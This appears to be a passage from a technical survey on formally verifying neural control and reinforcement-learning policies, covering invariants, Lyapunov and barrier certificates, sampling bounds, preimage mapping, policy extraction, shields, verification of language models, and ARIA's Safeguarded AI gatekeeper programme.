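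To prove safety, the solver first shows that no run reaches a bad state in its first $k$ states, and then that $k$ consecutive good states are never followed by a bad one. The second check can fail because of a sequence that starts in a state the system never reaches. The solver then increases $k$ and tries again.

In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Amir, Schapira and Katz built this method into whiRL 2.0. Eliyahu and colleagues had used the first version of whiRL to search runs of Aurora and Pensieve for violations, but that version could not prove that a property holds for runs of unlimited length.

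With the new version, Amir and colleagues proved two such properties of Aurora, the internet-traffic policy. If network conditions stay excellent, Aurora eventually raises its rate. This proof needed $k = 2$ and took a few seconds. If conditions stay poor, Aurora eventually lowers its rate. That proof needed $k = 5$ and took about 4.5 hours on a desktop computer.

Aurora's input contains the last ten sets of measurements, so two consecutive inputs share nine of them, and the solver can discard every sequence in which those nine differ. whiRL 2.0 can also ignore inputs that the user considers irrelevant. As with a permissive transition rule, proofs then remain valid, but counterexamples may not.

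Another way to prove that a system is always safe is to find an invariant, a set of states that includes every starting state and that no transition leaves. If the set contains no bad states, the system can never reach one. No algorithm can find a useful invariant in every case, so whiRL 2.0 searches for simple limits that may help to build one. It repeatedly halves a range and uses the verifier to determine which half contains the limit.

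Aurora sometimes lowers its rate under excellent conditions, when it should not. The search took a few seconds to find a limit on the size of these cuts. A second search looked for how severe packet loss had to be before Aurora was certain to slow down. Amir and colleagues repeated the second search for several copies of Aurora that they had trained to about the same reward. Some copies reacted to the absolute level of the losses and others to how much the losses had varied, so similar training rewards did not guarantee similar behavior on new inputs. These limits apply to single decisions, and a proof about whole runs needs a further argument.

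### Certificate functions

A certificate function assigns a number to every state, and a condition on how this number changes in one step proves a fact about all later steps. The best-known kind is the Lyapunov function, which proves that the state converges to a target $x^*$. On a region $S$ it must satisfy

$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ for } x \ne x^*, \qquad V(x_{t+1}) \le (1 - \kappa)\,V(x_t),$$

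with a fixed $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, and every step from $S$ must end in $S$.

For the scalar system with $u = -0.5x$, the function $V(x) = |x|$ works. The next state is $0.7x$, so $V$ falls by $0.3|x|$ at each step, and $\kappa = 0.3$. After $t$ steps, the distance from zero is $0.7^t$ times the original distance. Proving this one-step decrease removes the need to compute a reachable set for every future step. For a neural policy, the verifier treats the policy, the model of the environment and $V$ as one function and bounds the change in $V$ over the region.

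The requirement that the state remain in $S$ is easy to overlook. Verifiers usually work on boxes, and a state can leave a box while $V$ decreases. For example, with $V = x_1^2 + 100x_2^2$, a step from $(0.9, 0.5)$ to $(1.5, 0)$ lowers $V$ from 25.8 to 2.25 but leaves the box where both variables lie between $-1$ and $1$.

*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) combines both requirements in one query. The query checks that, for every state in the box, either $V$ is at least some threshold $\rho$, or $V$ falls by the required amount and the next state is in the box. The proof then covers every state in the box with $V < \rho$. Earlier methods used only a region bounded by a level of $V$ that fits inside the box. If $V$ is the squared distance from the centre of a square, the largest such region is a disc covering 79% of the square. In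 six dimensions, the corresponding ball fills only 8% of the cube.

A barrier function proves safety without proving convergence, so it suits systems with no resting point, such as a robot that patrols a corridor. It must be at most 0 at every starting state and above 0 at every unsafe state, and whenever it is at most 0, it must still be at most 0 after the next step. If the scalar system starts in $[-1, 1]$ and becomes unsafe at a distance of 2 from zero, then $B(x) = |x| - 1.5$ is a barrier function, because a state within 1.5 of zero moves to within 1.05 of it. Under the weaker policy $u = -0.2x$, the state never moves, so no Lyapunov function can decrease, but $B$ still proves safety.

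When chance affects the environment, a proof can often give only a probability. A reach-avoid supermartingale is a certificate that the system reaches a target set and avoids unsafe states on the way with probability at least $p$. It has four conditions:

- $V$ is never negative.
- $V \le 1$ at every starting state.
- $V \ge 1/(1-p)$ at every unsafe state.
- From every state outside the target with $V \le 1/(1-p)$, the expected value of $V$ after one step is lower by at least a fixed amount $\epsilon > 0$.

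For $p = 0.9$, unsafe states have $V \ge 10$. Since $V$ starts at 1 or less and falls on average, it can reach 10 in at most a tenth of all runs. $V$ also cannot be negative, so it cannot keep falling by $\epsilon$ forever, and the remaining runs must reach the target.

Suppose that in 1% of steps a gust pushes the scalar state by 10 in a random direction. The push then averages 0.1 in size, and with $V = |x|$ the expected next value is at most $0.7|x| + 0.1$. If the target is $|x| \le 0.5$ and states with $|x| \ge 10$ are unsafe, all four conditions hold with $\epsilon = 0.05$. The certificate guarantees at least a 90% probability of reaching the target while avoiding unsafe states, but the true probability is about 99%, because the state normally reaches the target within two steps.

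### Learning a certificate together with the policy

A suitable $V$ is rarely as obvious as $|x|$, so researchers often train the policy and the certificate together, in a loop between a learner and a verifier. The learner might propose $u = -0.1x$ with $V = |x|$. The verifier returns the counterexample $x = 1$, where $V$ rises to 1.1. The learner adds this state to its training data, adjusts the policy and the certificate, and proposes again. The loop gives a guarantee only when the verifier proves that no counterexample exists.

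Chang, Roohi and Gao used such a loop in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), with dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear functions, as the verifier. Yang and colleagues report that the method had trouble with more than two state variables. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025), Li, Zhong and colleagues found a more basic fault, which is that nothing in the design made the controller output the action that keeps the system at its target. The claimed proof of convergence was therefore unsound. In the scalar example, the policy $u = -0.5x + 0.01$ pushes the state away from zero, and it settles at about 0.033. A check that leaves out a small area around zero can miss this.

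Yang and colleagues later reduced the computation in this loop by using the slope-following search to find counterexamples during training and running α,β-CROWN only on the finished networks. They also built the policy so that it outputs the right action at the target. Their hardest system is a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and measures its surroundings with six lidar rays. A second network estimates the state from these measurements, and the proof covers eight variables, which describe the true state and the estimation error.

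Yang and colleagues treat time as a series of steps, whereas Li and colleagues prove the conditions for continuous time:

| System | Variables | Time | What the verifier proved | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | steps | convergence | 33 seconds |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | steps | convergence | 1.1 hours |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | steps | convergence | 8.9 hours |
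| Pendulum | 2 | continuous | convergence to a small region | 4 seconds |
| Cart and pole | 4 | continuous | convergence to a small region | 21 hours |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | continuous | the state never leaves a region | 58 hours |
| Full quadrotor | 12 | continuous | nothing | – |

In continuous time, the verifier has to bound the slope of $V$ in each variable multiplied by the speed at which that variable changes. Linear relaxations are loose for products, which explains much of the extra verification time. Discrete-time proofs avoid these products, but they apply only at the moments when the controller acts, so behavior between those moments needs a separate argument.

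On the two-variable systems, α,β-CROWN was 30 to 10,000 times as fast as dReal, which gave no answer for the cart and pole. Li and colleagues' newer training method also produced larger safe regions. For the cart and pole, it produced a verified controller in all five training runs, while the method from *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) succeeded once, with a region less than 1/300 as large.

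Li and colleagues simulated more than a million runs of the full quadrotor, and all converged. But a long enough search often still found states where the Lyapunov condition failed, so the certificate was invalid. This kind of proof therefore still does not work for a 12-variable system, although reachability analysis can cover five seconds of a 12-variable quadrotor's flight.

Using the curvature of the functions can make branch and bound faster. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) limits how quickly the slope can change, so the verifier can use the exact value and slope at the centre of each box. Halving a box then divides the error by about four, compared with two for a bound that uses only the centre's value. Each box takes longer to process, but the search needs fewer of them.

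### When the model is wrong

All these proofs are about a model of the system, so they may not hold for the real system. In the scalar example, suppose the true growth factor is 1.4 instead of the modeled 1.2. The closed loop becomes $x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t$, and $|x|$ still falls. If the true factor is 1.6, the closed loop becomes $x_{t+1} = 1.1x_t$, and the system diverges despite the engineer's proof of stability.

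An engineer who is unsure of the factor can prove the property for a whole range of values. For any factor between 1.1 and 1.3, the distance from zero shrinks by at least 20% a step. This makes verification harder because the unknown factor becomes an extra input. If a disturbance can push the state by up to 0.1 at each step, the Lyapunov proof shows only that the state approaches the interval from $-1/3$ to $1/3$. The barrier function $|x| - 1.5$ tolerates pushes of up to 0.45.

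Engineers can also learn about the dynamics from recorded data. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) does this for a controller that holds an iron ball at a set height. The system has three state variables, and dReal proved the Lyapunov conditions over a stated region. Such a proof still needs an assumption linking the recorded data to unrecorded states.

Assumptions about timing can reverse a result. In ARCH-COMP, three tools proved that a neural-network controller brings a pendulum into the required range in time. A fourth tool, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously instead of every 0.05 seconds, and with that assumption it found a run that misses the range.

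A safety proof can also give false confidence if it assumes too much about how people will behave. One of the benchmarks is a collision-avoidance system that tells a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot can choose how strongly to follow the advice. For an aircraft that starts about 130 feet above another and is descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations. Both found a violation of the required separation if the pilot always chooses the worst one.

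Sensors are often the weakest part of the model. The lidar proof by Yang and colleagues allows for uncertainty about the quadrotor's starting state but assumes exact measurements from then on. The model in the racing-car study left out rays that reflected away, which make a wall appear to be missing. For the remaining rays, more than 90% of the measured distances were within five centimetres of the model's prediction.

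With the reflective surfaces uncovered, one controller that Verisig had verified hit a wall in all ten runs, while another that Verisig had failed to verify completed eight of its ten runs safely. Simulations with five rays missing near the turn predicted the crashes much better than Verisig's results did. Four of the verified controllers were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of these simulations, and in zero, four, nine and nine of their ten real runs, respectively.

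## When a full proof is too expensive

Simulations predicted the racing car's crashes well, and they also work for policies that are too large to verify. Engineers who cannot get a full proof can sample the policy's behaviour, map its unsafe inputs, replace it with a policy that is easier to verify, or override its unsafe actions at run time, though each option has different drawbacks.

### What clean samples prove

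The earlier calculation for a million clean tests works for any number of samples. If $p$ is the probability that the policy violates the property on a randomly drawn input, the chance that $n$ independent draws show no violation is

$$(1-p)^n \le e^{-pn}.$$

If $p$ is above $\ln(1/\delta)/n$, this chance is below $\delta$. After $n$ clean samples, an engineer can therefore state with confidence $1-\delta$ that

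$$p \le \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

To show that $p$ is at most 0.001 with $\delta$ at one in a million, the engineer needs $13.8155/0.001$ samples, or 13,816 after rounding up. Lowering $\delta$ to one in a billion raises this only to 20,724, but lowering the bound on $p$ to 0.0001 takes ten times as many samples.

Sampling scales well because the formula doesn't depend on the number of inputs or the size of the network. But the formula only bounds how often violations occur under the distribution the samples were drawn from. Suppose a policy has 40 inputs and the engineer samples each one uniformly over its range. The box covering the middle 75% of every range has $0.75^{40}$, or about a hundred-thousandth, of the total volume. A policy that fails everywhere in that box and nowhere else has an 87% chance of passing the test with 13,816 samples.

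If the inputs in deployment cluster around the middle of their ranges, this policy will fail every time. An adversary who can choose the inputs needs only one failing point in the box, and a gradient-based search may find it quickly.

Sampling from inputs recorded during deployment helps with the first problem until conditions change or retraining leads the policy into different states. Successive decisions in one run are not independent, so when estimating safety over time, each sample should be a whole run.

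### Mapping the unsafe inputs

A verifier that reports a violation usually gives one counterexample. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* that two policies can get the same verdict even if one fails in a tiny area and the other in many places. The preimage of a set of outputs, which is the set of all inputs that lead to those outputs, would show the difference.

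Computing an exact preimage is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a 3-SAT formula. The exact method cuts the input region into polytopes (regions with flat sides), one for each on-off pattern the ReLU units can take there.

The tool PREMAP, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, describe, uses linear bounds instead. The earlier two-input network, $y = \mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2) + \mathrm{relu}(x_1-x_2)$, shows the idea. Suppose outputs above 1.5 are unsafe. A ReLU never outputs less than its input, so

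$$y \ge (x_1 + x_2) + (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_1,$$

and every point with $x_1 > 0.75$ is unsafe. This strip has an area of 0.5, while the whole unsafe region has an area of 0.5625, so the strip covers 89% of it. The rest consists of two small triangles beside the strip. PREMAP finds more of the region by splitting it, as in branch and bound.

The strip can supply examples for retraining, but avoiding it does not make the policy safe, because the triangles lie outside it. Blocking all unsafe inputs requires an outer set that contains every one of them. The earlier bound $y \le x_1 + 2$ gives such a set, since $y$ can exceed 1.5 only where $x_1 > -0.5$. PREMAP computes both inner and outer sets, and the outer set can take much less time. For Dubins rejoin, a task in which the policy steers an aircraft into formation, PREMAP took 590 seconds to find an inner set covering 75% of the preimage, but only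 42 seconds to find an outer set about 24% too large.

ε-ProVe, the method from the 2023 paper on safe regions, replaces the bounds with samples. It runs the network on 3,500 random points in a box. If all the outputs are safe, it labels the box safe, and if all are unsafe, it labels the box unsafe. If the results are mixed, it splits the box and repeats the test on each half. For up to 10,000 boxes, this guarantees with 99.9% confidence that at most 0.5% of the volume of each box has the wrong label. On two small networks with two inputs, exact counting took more than three hours each, while ε-ProVe took less than half a second and came within one percentage point of the true safe share.

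RF-ProVe (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025, *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*) uses random forests, which are large collections of decision trees. It labels 20,000 random inputs by running the network, then trains shallow trees that cut the input region into boxes. It keeps the boxes in which every labelled point belongs to the preimage and tests them with new samples. At the paper's settings, the formula gives 1,379 samples per box. Without these tests, the error on a lunar-landing policy was 3.5% instead of 0.3%.

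RF-ProVe's guarantee has two weaknesses. The 0.1% risk of accepting a bad box applies to each box separately, so with 1,000 bad candidates the tool could accept one on average. Doubling the samples to 2,757 per box would reduce the risk of accepting any of them to 0.1%. The tool also skips the new samples when a box already contains enough training points. Those points are not an independent test, because the tree drew the box around them based on their shared label.

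The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues reproduces the RF-ProVe paper's comparison of the methods. The table also lists the number of pieces in each map, which the survey leaves out.

| Task | Method | Coverage | Error | Pieces | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | exact | 100% | 0% | 131 | 6,352 |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 15 | 12.8 |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.02% | 122 | 0.65 |
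| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 15 | 0.3 |
| Cart-pole | PREMAP | 75.5% | 0% | 66 | 32.4 |
| Cart-pole | ε-ProVe | 76.5% | 0.27% | 72 | 2 |
| Cart-pole | RF-ProVe | 76.8% | 0.3% | 22 | 4.5 |
| Lunar lander | PREMAP | 75.1% | 0% | 97 | 85.4 |
| Lunar lander | ε-ProVe | 76.5% | 0.5% | 440 | 12.2 |
| Lunar lander | RF-ProVe | 75.6% | 0.3% | 42 | 59 |
| Dubins rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 1,002 | 656 |
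| Dubins rejoin | ε-ProVe | 85.0% | 0.3% | 4,929 | 260 |
| Dubins rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 136 | 66 |

Coverage is the volume of the map divided by the volume of the true preimage. Nobody knows the true volume for the larger networks, so the researchers estimate it by drawing random inputs and counting how many belong to the preimage. They used 10,000 samples for every approximate method. If 5,000 samples fall in the preimage, a measured coverage of 90% has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, but if only 100 do, the standard error is 3 points. PREMAP proves that every point in its map belongs to the preimage, but its coverage is still an estimate. The error column gives the share of the map that lies outside the preimage.

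The methods stop once they reach a coverage target, which was 90% for VCAS and Dubins rejoin and 75% for the other two tasks. The small differences in coverage on the first three tasks therefore don't show which method is better. Dubins rejoin is the exception, because only RF-ProVe reached the target there. ε-ProVe ran into memory problems, and PREMAP probably stopped at a limit on its number of splits.

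The exact method took 6,352 seconds even though the networks are tiny. VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that advises on climbing and descending, consists of nine networks. Each has a single hidden layer of 21 units, according to *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023). The Dubins rejoin network has 512 hidden units. PREMAP's times in the table may be out of date, because *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) introduces a faster successor, PREMAP2.

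The tests mapped the inputs for which a chosen action or pair of actions scores highest, whether or not that choice is dangerous, but the survey describes the figures as coverage of the unsafe preimage. Coverage also measures volume rather than how often the system visits each state, so a map that covers 75% of the volume may miss the part where the policy spends most of its time.

### Replacing the network

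If a network is too hard to verify, an engineer can deploy a simpler policy that has learned from it. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama do this with decision trees in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single inputs, such as whether the ball is left of a certain point, and each path through the tests ends in an action. The tree therefore divides the input space into a limited number of boxes, and the policy takes the same action everywhere within a box.

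Their algorithm, VIPER, trains a tree to imitate the network. It runs the current tree, records which action the network would have taken in each state the tree reached, adds these examples to the data and trains a new tree. VIPER also makes some states count more than others. If $V(s)$ is the return the network expects from state $s$ and $Q(s,a)$ is the return after first taking action $a$, the weight of a state is

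$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

VIPER weights each state by the loss from the worst possible action. In Pong, the choice of action hardly matters while the ball is far away, but a wrong move just before it arrives loses the point. The weighting focuses the decision tree's training on such moments. VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes to play Atari Pong perfectly, while a tree trained by the same kind of imitation without weights needed 7,967.

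The Pong tree matched the network's score of 21 out of 21, although the tree's inputs were the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle instead of the screen image. Bastani and colleagues could compute in under three seconds how much noise the tree tolerated at a given state. For a neural policy with the same inputs, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four states and failed to finish a fifth within an hour.

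Bastani and colleagues had no model of the Atari game, so they could not prove that the tree always wins. They instead built a simpler version in which the ball bounces off a wall and the player must never miss it. A tree with 31 nodes played 50 perfect games, but the solver Z3 found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. Fifty perfect games are weak evidence anyway, because the failure rate could still be as high as about 6% at 95% confidence. After the researchers either changed the tree's action in that area or lengthened the paddle slightly, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the player never loses.

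For the cart and pole, a three-node tree matched the network's perfect score of 200. The proof that the pole stays up covers only ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. A perfect score required only that the pole not fall too far, so neither the network nor a tree extracted from it was stable when the task was to balance the pole in place. Proving stability near the target required training another tree on a conventional controller. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes kept 96% of the network's reward, but Bastani and colleagues report no proof about its behaviour.

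A proof about the tree does not apply to the original network. In the simplified Pong game, the fault was in the tree alone, and Bastani and colleagues note that they cannot tell whether the network has other faults. If an engineer verifies the tree but deploys the network because it scores slightly higher, the deployed policy is unverified. Proving that the two policies always act alike would require verifying the network too.

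In *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, Tian, Zhi and colleagues avoid this gap by training the simpler policy directly. They divide the state space into boxes, and a network sets the coefficients of a linear formula for each box. After training, the engineer can extract the exact formulas, so the verifier checks the policy that will run. The rewards were comparable to those of ordinary networks in all the tests.

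Tian and colleagues verified their policies up to 438 times as fast as Verisig 2.0 verified conventionally trained networks for the same tasks. For a 12-variable quadrotor, they computed the reachable states for 15 steps in 1,054 seconds, while two other tools completed only two steps for a conventional network in two hours. However, the quadrotor policy needed only one box to reach the required reward, so one linear formula per control input can solve the task. The speed advantage could shrink on a task that needs many boxes.

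### Overruling unsafe actions

A shield is a program that checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any that would make a violation unavoidable. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes shields as treating the policy as a black box and interfering as little as possible. The policy can therefore be any size and needs no verification.

For a system with a finite number of states, an engineer can build a shield in four steps:

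1. List every state and action, and all the states that could follow each combination.
2. Mark the unsafe states.
3. Mark every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state, and repeat until no new states qualify.
4. For each unmarked state, store the actions that can lead only to unmarked states.

Suppose a robot approaches a wall at a speed of up to three cells per step. At each step it can change its speed by one or keep it, and then it moves. With two free cells ahead and a speed of three, the robot has not crashed yet, but even if it brakes fully, it reaches the wall at a speed of two and crashes on the next step. Step 3 therefore marks this state. With three free cells and a speed of two, accelerating would bring the robot to the wall at a speed of three, too fast to stop. The shield blocks that action but lets the robot hold its speed or brake.

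The shield depends on a model of the environment because steps 1 and 3 use the list of possible next states. If the brakes sometimes fail in reality but the model leaves this out, a robot that the shield allowed to hold its speed can still crash. If the model allows for any number of brake failures in a row, step 3 marks every state in which the robot is moving, and the shield never lets it start.

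A probabilistic shield avoids this extreme by assigning a probability to each failure and blocking only actions whose risk is too high. The tool Tempest computes such shields. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that connects Tempest to Gymnasium, a common interface for training environments, so the shield can also protect the system during training.

The number of states is the main limit on shields. Twelve variables with ten values each give $10^{12}$ states, and according to the survey, researchers have demonstrated shields mainly in small, discrete tasks. Engineers can reduce the number of states by leaving out variables that do not affect safety. In continuous systems, a barrier function can replace the stored list, but someone first has to find and verify it.

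### Choosing a method

Sampling is always worth doing first, because it is quick and may reveal a violation. It is enough on its own only if nobody can manipulate the inputs, the samples match the conditions in deployment, and the application can tolerate the remaining violation rate.

If the engineer can choose the policy and the state consists of a few meaningful numbers, a tree or a piecewise-linear policy is the best option. The engineer can measure the loss in performance before deployment, whereas the risk in an unverified network is unknown. If the policy must remain a large network, a shield offers the strongest protection, provided the safety-relevant variables have a reliable model that is small enough to analyse.

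Mapping is most useful after a verifier has found a violation, when the engineer must decide where to retrain the policy or hand control to a backup. RF-ProVe's speed matters more than its small error for retraining, but a backup that must take over at every unsafe input requires a proven outer set such as PREMAP's.

A policy that takes in camera images rarely has a small set of meaningful inputs or a reliable model of its surroundings. When it has neither, sampling may be the only practical method of these.

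## How far proofs reach towards general AI systems

A language model is a policy that chooses the next token (a word or part of a word) based on the text so far. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train these models to write code and operate computers. The table compares one such model with networks from the earlier sections.

| Network | Parameters | What verifiers have settled |
|---|---|---|
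| Largest spheres classifier | 20,000 | one safety property over a 40-dimensional ball |
| Image transformers in VNN-COMP 2026 | 68,000–76,000 | 61.5% of 200 queries about images |
| Aircraft taxiing network | 203,000 | all 60 queries |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 18 queries about photographs, some changing one pixel |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | nothing comparable |

R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has about 3.3 million times as many parameters as the taxiing network. Many leading developers don't publish the size of their models.

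The inputs differ just as much. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about $10^{470}$ possible texts of 100 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model may have to try every text. A practical proof therefore has to cover a structured set of texts, such as all texts that match a pattern.

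### Attention

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector and use units called attention heads to pass information between tokens. For each pair of tokens, a head computes a score by multiplying a vector from one token (the query) with a vector from the other (the key), entry by entry, and adding up the products. The softmax function turns the scores $s_j$ into positive weights that add up to 1:

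$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_l e^{s_l}}.$$

An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors called values. Marzari and colleagues note that attention and softmax violate the assumption that a network is piecewise linear. A network that uses them remains nonlinear even after fixing which ReLU units are on.

Softmax is the easier part. Suppose a verifier has a range for each score and must find the largest possible output in one direction. The output is a weighted average of the tokens' values, so raising a token's score increases the output if that token's value is above the average and lowers it if the value is below. In the worst case, every score is therefore at one end of its range. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) builds on exact optimisation of this kind to get the tightest bound that separate score ranges allow. It increased the share of proofs that succeeded on small attention models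 that classify images of digits and clothing.

The products are harder. If a query entry $q$ and a key entry $k$ both lie between $-1$ and $1$, two planes bound their product from above:

$$qk \le 1 + q - k, \qquad qk \le 1 - q + k.$$

Which plane is better depends on the rest of the network. For $qk + q - k$, for example, the first plane gives an upper bound of 5 and the second gives 1, which is the true maximum. Using the lower of the two planes at every point would be tighter than either plane alone, but the bound would no longer be linear, and the number of cases would grow exponentially with the number of layers.

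In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) use a ReLU to rewrite the lower of the two planes, in this example as $1 + q - k - \mathrm{relu}(2(q-k))$. The verifier can then replace the ReLU with a line of adjustable slope, as α-CROWN does. They ran 1,400 robustness queries on ten models that judge whether a text is positive or negative, including the compact language model TinyBERT. Their bounds were tighter on most queries but took longer to compute. Each query lets the vectors of chosen words move by up to $\epsilon$, so it may cover some synonyms but not a rewritten sentence.

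Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that the products in attention make finding the exact worst case NP-hard, even with two tokens, if the query varies and each token lies in a box. If the query is fixed, an algorithm can find the exact worst case in polynomial time for boxes and ellipsoids. For varying queries, Ataei also gives a bound whose error shrinks with the square of the perturbation. On all 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2 model, this bound was typically 4 to 20 times as tight as those of CROWN and α-CROWN.

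Each of these certificates covers a single head, so they do not limit what GPT-2 writes. Long texts make a proof about the whole model much harder. For 1,000 tokens, each head computes about 500,000 scores, and each score is a sum of 64 products. Across 144 heads, a proof would have to bound about 4.6 billion products.

For a single prompt, though, guarantees about complete language models are possible. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's response has a given property. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so its possible responses form a tree, which BEAVER searches. Suppose the search has found unacceptable responses with a total probability of 0.2 and acceptable ones with a total of 0.5. The unexplored branches account for the remaining 0.3, so the probability of an unacceptable response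 is between 0.2 and 0.5.

In tests on five language models and three safety tasks, BEAVER identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling-based verifier, with fewer runs of the model. But the limits it calculates each hold for only one prompt, and changing one word requires a new calculation. BEAVER can extend them to a distribution of prompts by sampling, which brings back the problem that users may not write prompts like those in the sample.

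### Memory and several agents

Most verifiers in the earlier sections treat a policy as a function of the current observation. A recurrent policy also has a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at each step and uses as memory. Marzari and colleagues therefore ask whether any hidden state that a real history could produce leads to an unsafe action.

These hidden states are hard to describe without including impossible ones. Suppose one memory unit is 1 if the last obstacle was on the left, and another is 1 if it was on the right. No history sets both to 1, but a box that covers the range of each unit includes that combination, and the verifier may report a violation there. Following the network step by step from a known starting state can exclude such combinations, but the computation grows quickly with the number of steps. A transformer has the same difficulty with long histories,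 although it rereads earlier tokens instead of compressing them into a hidden state.

Each added agent multiplies the number of possible joint states, so ten robots with 100 states each have $10^{20}$. Marzari and colleagues propose checking each agent separately and counting the team as unsafe if any agent can violate the property. This keeps the computation manageable, but it can miss failures in which no single agent violates the property. For example, two robots can each enter a narrow corridor that looks empty and meet in the middle. Marzari and colleagues leave open when separate checks are enough.

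This gap affects plans for electricity grids. Researchers want to use multi-agent reinforcement learning to coordinate car batteries and heat pumps, but industry has not adopted it because it lacks safety guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

### When nobody can write the property

Faster verifiers would still need a formal property to check. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must keep visiting two offices, stay out of the conference room when it is occupied, and visit the break room at least once. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, can express these requirements in one line because the model of the building records where the robot is and whether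 the conference room is occupied.

An instruction such as "answer customers honestly and helpfully" has no comparable translation into conditions on tokens. A second network could label answers as honest or dishonest, but a proof would show only that this network labels the policy's answers honest, even where the label is wrong.

An engineer could instead prove a general property that doesn't depend on knowing the task, such as a limit on how fast the output changes with the input. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that enforcing such a limit everywhere reduces accuracy too much to justify the small guarantees it provides. A language model's output also sometimes needs to change sharply after a small change to the input, such as adding "not" to an instruction.

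### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, who worked with Soletskyi on the spheres classifier, is a leading advocate of extending proofs to powerful AI anyway. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), he and his co-authors proposed combining a world model, which describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, with a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification. For an electricity grid, the world model might describe demand and equipment failures, and the specification might limit the probability of a blackout to one in a million per year.

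Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, turned this into a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. He argued that tests cover only a finite set of prompts, while users can combine prompts and tools in many more ways. He proposed a "gatekeeper" that allows an AI system to operate only within proven limits. Advanced AI models would help write the world model, search for proofs and train an easily verified controller. People would audit the world model and the specification, and a small, formally verified program would check the proofs, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found them.

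Critics doubt that anyone can write an adequate model of the world. The racing car in the earlier experiments crashed because of lidar reflections that its model left out, and a city has many more such details. Dalrymple replies that the model needs to cover only what matters for one task and can include uncertainty about the rest. In *Safeguarded AI*, an updated plan from May 2026, Ammann adds a monitor that compares observations with the model and a backup controller for critical systems. The approach is plausible for a power grid, where engineers already have good models. It helps less with a general assistant, because the model would have to predict how people respond to the assistant's advice.

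Harm is also hard to define. The programme would start with applications where people can measure it, and set limits such as how much more likely a harmful outcome may be than if the system did nothing. Ammann also wants those affected to help decide which risks are acceptable. This approach suits harms such as blackouts or medicine shortages, but manipulation and a gradual loss of human control are much harder to define formally. The reply therefore supports guarantees against particular harms, but not a guarantee of general safety.

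Another objection is that nobody can list every physical input a system might receive. Proponents answer that a proof doesn't need a list. Dalrymple wants guarantees over an infinite family of starting conditions, and the Lyapunov proofs described earlier already cover infinitely many states. But someone still has to define the set that the proof covers. A range of demand in megawatts is easy to define, but no known formula picks out all camera images that contain a pedestrian.

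t3n's *„Nicht in den Abgrund hineinfahren“* raises the problem of scale, noting that gatekeepers were still hypothetical and that formal verification worked only for fairly small systems. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who joined the programme as scientific director, replied that advanced systems are so complex that there is no choice but to use AI to guard against AI. Even if he is right about the need, that does not show that the method will work.

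### What the programme does now

Safeguarded AI has since moved away from verifying AI systems themselves. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have many of the abilities that the machine-learning part of the programme was meant to develop. ARIA cancelled that part and redirected its £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

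The tools are meant to let many AI agents write software and other designs along with machine-checkable proofs. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. ARIA dropped the planned second phase of applications to physical systems but let existing projects finish. The programme ends in late 2027.

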